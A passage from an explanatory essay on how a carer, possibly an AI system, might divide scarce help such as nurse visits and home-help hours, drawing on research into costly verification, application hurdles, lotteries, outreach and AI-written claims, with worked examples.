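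The people a carer exists to help, such as those with dementia or severe depression, often plan poorly too. Elokda and colleagues suggest software that bids on people's behalf. This would spare them the arithmetic, but the software would still have to find out whether a person's need was urgent that day, and some people would have better software than others.

Using one currency for every kind of help raises a similar concern. Somebody might accept a cold flat in exchange for faster journeys and fall ill in the winter, even though in theory combining several kinds of help leaves nobody worse off, because people can give up what they value less for what they value more. A carer could avoid the worst of this by providing meals, heating and medicine without tokens, and keeping the bidding for things people can safely go without for a week or two. For example, Ana and Ben could bid over who has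 the cleaner on Friday, when both have visitors coming.

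## Checking claims and finding people who do not ask

Caps and tokens let a carer divide help without finding out who is telling the truth, but they don't show that all of Ana's days are bad or that Ben's flat really burned down. Somebody has to check those claims, perhaps by ringing the pharmacy or sending a district nurse. A nurse can't look after anyone during the hour she spends checking a claim, so the carer has to decide which claims are worth checking.

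### Checking one claim at a time

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best way to give one item to one of several people when the carer can check claims but can't charge money. One person, the "favoured agent", gets the item unchecked unless somebody else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is above a threshold. If one is, the carer compares everyone's claims in this way, including the favoured agent's, and checks the highest. That person gets the item if the claim is true, and somebody else gets it if not.

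Suppose a carer can give one nurse's visit to Ana, Ben or Dev. Each of them would gain between 0 and 10 points of welfare from a visit this week, with every amount equally likely, and only they know how much. Checking Ben's or Dev's claim takes 0.8 points' worth of staff time, while checking Ana's takes 1.8 because three hospitals hold her records.

To set the threshold, the carer finds a number t* for each person that satisfies

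average of (the larger of t and t*) − average of t = cost of a check

where t is what the visit would bring that person. For Ana, t* is 6. Her benefit averages 5 points, and if every amount below 6 counted as 6, the average would be 6.8, which is 1.8 more. Subtracting the cost of checking her gives 6 − 1.8 = 4.2. For Ben and Dev, t* is 4, and the same subtraction gives 3.2. The best default is the person with the highest result, so it is Ana, and 4.2 is the threshold. Ben or Dev must therefore claim more than 5 points to trigger a check.

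| Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Dev's benefit | What the carer does if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | Gives Ana the visit and checks nobody |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | Checks Ben and gives him the visit |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | Checks Ana and gives her the visit |
| 8 | 7.5 | 3 | Checks Ben and gives him the visit |

In the first and last rows, the carer visits someone who gains less from the visit than another person would. The carer accepts these mistakes because the burden of the checks needed to avoid them all would outweigh the benefit.

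Suppose Dev, whose benefit is 3, claims 10. His is now the highest claim, so the carer checks it, finds that it is false and gives the visit to someone else. He would have got nothing by being honest either, so the lie gains him nothing. Ben and Dev can only ever get the visit after a check. Ana can get it without one, but only when the other two claim little, and then she gets it whatever she says. So nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others do. (Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns carers who have only people's reports to go on.)

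With points deducted for checks, this rule averages 6.6 points per visit. Drawing lots averages 5, and checking the highest claim every time averages 6.4. A carer that already knew everything would average 7.5.

### Why the best rule has a favourite

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that every best rule either begins by picking a favourite or is a lottery among such rules. This seems odd for a rule designed to find the person who would benefit most.

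When all the claims are low, checking isn't worthwhile, but somebody should still get the visit. If it always goes to Ana on those days, the carer can also skip the check when hers is the only high claim, because she would have got the visit with a low claim too and had no reason to exaggerate. If the carer drew lots instead, Ana would have a reason to exaggerate, and the carer would have to check her.

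Being the default is a smaller advantage than it sounds. In the example, Ana gets the visit about 35% of the time, and Ben and Dev each get it about 32% of the time. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a case in which the default recipient gets the item only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the other person nearly always has a better claim that takes almost no effort to check.

A more serious problem is that the carer tends to favour people who are hard to check. Dev could try to become the default by refusing to let anyone see his records. People may also suspect that the carer is biased, and Ben-Porath and colleagues accept that it may be worth treating everyone alike to avoid this, even if the results are somewhat worse. In the example, if Ana, Ben and Dev take turns as the default, with the best threshold for each, the average falls only from 6.61 points to 6.54. If the three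 were equally hard to check, taking turns would not lower the average.

Penalties for lying reduce the number of checks a carer needs. If the penalty hurts a liar as much as a visit would have helped, the carer has to check only half as many claims. But a claim can be false because the person is confused. A man with early dementia may say he hasn't seen a nurse for a month when one came on Tuesday, and he should not lose next week's visit for that.

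Sometimes the carer can check a claim only after it has given the help. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) studied this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. When there are many claimants, the best rule is for the carer to shortlist everyone whose claim is above a threshold, add a fraction of those below it, and draw the winner at random from the list. Including some people with weaker claims gives them a chance of getting help if they are honest, so they have less reason to lie.

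All of this is easier if the carer takes on the burden of checking claims. When people have to prove their own claims, they may ask for less than they are due. Zumer and colleagues show that dividing help in proportion to claims can't reliably keep people honest if proving a true claim is any burden to them.

### Making people work for help

Many services make asking a nuisance, with queues, long forms or a trip to an office, instead of checking every claim. The hurdle is meant to put off people who need little, as the burden of begging does for chicks in Godfray's model.

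The basic argument, from Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), is that a burdensome application can separate people who would gain a lot from a benefit from those who would gain little, without anyone checking their claims. If the benefit is worth 100 units of welfare to one person and 10 to another, and applying takes 11 units from each, the first person applies and ends up 89 units better off, while the second stays away.

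A restriction on help works better if it burdens the people it is meant to deter more than those it is meant to help. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest choosing a form of help that only the intended people want. A $5,000 cash payment attracts people who are hiding other income. Giving $3,000 in cash and $2,000 in basic housing instead is just as good for poor people who would have rented that housing anyway, but worth less to people who can afford better. Similarly, a plain cooked lunch delivered at noon will attract fewer people who don't need it than a restaurant voucher would.

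A hurdle can also burden the wrong person. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a little girl with viral encephalitis who wanted to be at home, but whose public health insurance would pay only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her, but most people in her position get no such help.

Effort spent getting over a hurdle also helps nobody, so *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, by Hartline and Roughgarden, subtracts it from the benefit. Suppose two people want the same appointment, which is worth 9 points to one and 6 to the other, and it goes to whoever will queue longer. The second person gives up once the wait has cancelled out the 6 points they would gain. The winner has waited just as long, so they gain only 3. A lottery would produce 7.5 on average. Queueing is better only if one person values the appointment more than three times as much as the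 other. If it is worth 9 and 2, the queue produces 7 points and the lottery 5.5.

In their more general result, the best method depends on how benefits vary between people. If a few people gain far more than everyone else, a contest of effort can be best. But if benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 10, as with Ana, Ben and Dev, no hurdle does better than a lottery, which produces 5 points. Checking produced 6.6 in that example, so a carer that can check claims should usually do so rather than make everyone queue.

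### Two field studies of hurdles

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of making people apply for aid in person, using 400 Indonesian villages. The government was expanding a programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. It judged who was poor from about 30 easily observed facts, such as the roof material and whether the family owned a motorbike. In half the villages, officials listed families who might qualify, visited them and enrolled those who passed. In the other half, people had to travel a few kilometres to apply and wait in line for the same test, which took about half a day.

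In villages where people had to apply, the families who received the money were poorer, with 21% lower consumption per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest households were twice as likely to get it. The officials' lists missed some of these households, and applying gave them a way to make themselves known, even though having to apply might have put them off.

Even so, only about 60% of the very poorest applied. Making the trip longer or requiring both spouses to come did not help. A longer trip put off rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. Alatas and colleagues conclude from their model of people's choices that the small hurdle of applying worked mostly because better-off families expected to fail the test and stayed away.

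In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The closures most affected people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

The number of recipients fell by a larger percentage than the number of applications, which suggests that many of those who gave up would have qualified. For example, suppose 100 people apply and 50 succeed before the closure, and 90 apply and 42 succeed after it. If the remaining 90 had the same chances as before, 8 of the 10 missing applicants would have succeeded, compared with half of the original 100. Some of the drop might instead come from people who still applied but filled in the forms badly without help.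 Either way, people who met the standard lost money they were due.

These findings are compatible, because the Indonesian villagers gained a new way to ask that ended in a simple test, while the Americans lost help with a complicated process that already existed. Deshpande and Li think that crowding at the neighbouring offices mattered more than longer journeys or a lack of information. This is encouraging for AI, since an AI system that helps people fill in forms can serve many at once.

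### People who ask for too little

Checks and hurdles guard against people who ask for too much, but Chloe asks for 1 hour of home help when she could use 4. Like the patients in *BayesBench* who played down their symptoms, she understates her need, which gives the carer a reason to overlook her. Caps and proportional shares don't correct this. With tokens, she gets nothing on the days she doesn't bid. A carer that checks only the highest claims never checks hers, and a hurdle might stop her from asking at all.

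A default recipient can help here. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, the carer doesn't need to hear from the default unless someone else's claim passes the threshold. The carer could make the widower who tells callers he is fine the default, and he would then get the visit without asking in any week when no other claim passed. He fits their criteria fairly well, because the formula favours people who are likely to benefit and hard to check. But when another claim does pass, his own report counts again, and he will say he needs nothing. The carer would then have to rely on its own estimate of his need.

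Chloe might ask for only one hour because she does not know she can have four, because she thinks others need the time more, or because she dislikes having a stranger in her flat for half the day. A carer can address the first two reasons by telling her what is available and how it divides its help. The third is her choice, and a carer that sent four hours of help anyway would be treating her like a baby in Hinton's analogy.

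A concrete offer would help tell these apart. "Someone can come on Thursday from nine until one. Would you like that?" is easier to accept than "How much help do you need?", because Chloe doesn't have to describe herself as needy. If she understands the offer and still wants one hour, she should get one hour.

### Looking for people in trouble

An AI system could phone a thousand clients every morning and still miss a widower who says he is fine when he isn't. Suppose that 20 of the thousand are in serious trouble that only a visit would reveal, and that volunteers can make 100 visits a week. If the AI picks clients at random each week, the visits will reach an average of 2 of the 20 each time. After ten weeks, about 35% of clients will still not have had a visit, whereas a rota would have reached everyone.

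Outside evidence could speed this up a great deal. Suppose a pharmacy reports that 50 clients have not collected their usual medicine, and that 10 of them are among the 20 in trouble. If the service visited those 50 first, then another 50 at random, it would find between 10 and 11 people in trouble in the first week, on average, instead of 2. The random visits would still be worth making, because someone who never sees a doctor has no prescription and would not appear in the pharmacy's report. The service would also learn from these visits whom its records overlook.

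However, 40 of the 50 people who missed a prescription would be fine, and would still get a visit from a volunteer because the pharmacy had reported the missed prescription. Some would be touched, others would be furious, and a few could be harmed. A woman hiding an illness from a violent husband, or hiding from him altogether, might be much safer if nobody visited. People who learn that a missed prescription leads to a visit may also stop using that pharmacy.

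Consent to monitoring is hard to get when it matters most, because someone who won't ask for help is unlikely to agree to be monitored. A carer could ask earlier, while the person is well. Most people can sensibly answer a question like "If you miss two deliveries in a row, may I ring your daughter?", and they can change their minds later. The service should also promise to use what it learns only to offer help, because people have good reason to keep quiet if a record that prompts a visit can later be used to cut their hours.

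The first response should also be small, because a friendly phone call based on a wrong guess does much less damage than the police breaking down a door. Outreach also adds to the demand for help. If the volunteers find ten people who need a nurse, the nurse has no more hours than before, so a service that looks for people should keep some hours free for those it finds.

### What cheap questions change

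If AI greatly reduced the benefit lost to each check, a carer would have less need of a default recipient. Suppose checking any of the three people reduced the benefit by only 0.05 points. The threshold would fall so far that any claim above 1 by Ben or Dev would trigger a check, and the average benefit would be at least 7.45 of a possible 7.5 points.

An AI can ask Dev twenty detailed questions with almost no effort, but he can invent the answers, so asking doesn't verify his claim. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that if a check reveals nothing, the carer can do no better than give the item to whoever it already expected to benefit most. Specific answers are easier to verify than general pleas, but the check itself may still take as much work as before, particularly if a nurse has to go and look.

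Questions that take the AI little time probably help more with people who understate their needs. The widower will say he is fine, but he doesn't want to deceive anyone, so he may answer truthfully when the AI asks what he ate yesterday. An overworked receptionist wouldn't have time to ask that, or to call back on Friday to ask whether he had been shopping.

An AI doesn't get tired of a conversation, but someone with pneumonia does, and a forty-question interview makes help harder to get even if nobody intended that. The AI should therefore stop asking once further answers could no longer change its decision. For example, if Ana already has the strongest claim by a wide margin, she shouldn't have to describe her bathroom.

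### Claims written with AI

Claimants can use AI too, and this weakens any rule that relies on how well people put their case. Employers already face the problem.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, cite evidence that employers value customised job applications less than they used to, and that tailored cover letters now predict less well who gets hired.

In Qian and Yu's model, an employer can see applicants' credentials and work history but has to judge their other qualities from reports such as letters. Applicants can make these reports look better than the truth, and how easily they can do so depends on a skill unrelated to the job, such as being good with AI. A strong letter may then come from a good applicant or from someone who is good at embellishing letters. As applicants differ more in this skill, the benefit of using reports shrinks towards zero, and the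 best rule comes close to hiring on credentials and work history alone. Qian and Yu proved that no screening rule based on such reports can avoid this, however complicated.

They recommend two tracks while reports still provide some benefit. The employer takes people with strong credentials without asking for a letter, and offers some of the others an optional route with a demanding standard for reports. This captures nearly all the remaining benefit and spares most applicants the effort. An employer who ignores that effort might keep demanding letters that take almost as much effort as the job is worth to applicants, even though the letters no longer affect who gets it.

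A home-help service could copy the first track by giving hours directly to people whose nurse's assessment already shows a serious need. The second track would need changing, because in the model it admits only good applicants who are also unusually skilled at polishing reports. That may be tolerable for a job, but a sick man shouldn't go without help because he is bad at using AI. The service could offer people whose records suggest mild needs a conversation and a check instead of asking them for a written case.

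AI also makes applying easier, but only for people who have it. A form that now takes one person a minute may still take a neighbour with no computer an afternoon, which could deter them from applying. The Indonesian programme shows what might happen if applying became effortless for everyone. Even the very poorest families rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing the asset test, and some families well above the limit had a chance of 5% or more. Suppose 10 very poor families have a 40% chance each and 90 better-off families have a 5% chance each. If an AI applied for all of them, only the test would screen them, and on average 4 very poor families and 4.5 better-off ones would pass. If the trip and the queue deterred all but 9 of the better-off families, on average fewer than one of those 9 would pass.

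But AI could help people like Chloe more than people like Dev, who never had trouble asking. Qian and Yu mention evidence that AI assistance helps weaker writers most, and that earlier writing software got more people hired by making their résumés clearer. An assistant that knows Chloe's week could point out that she is entitled to four hours and draft the request for her. The widower's assistant might notice that he has stopped ordering food. It should ask him before telling anyone, and he may well say no the first time.
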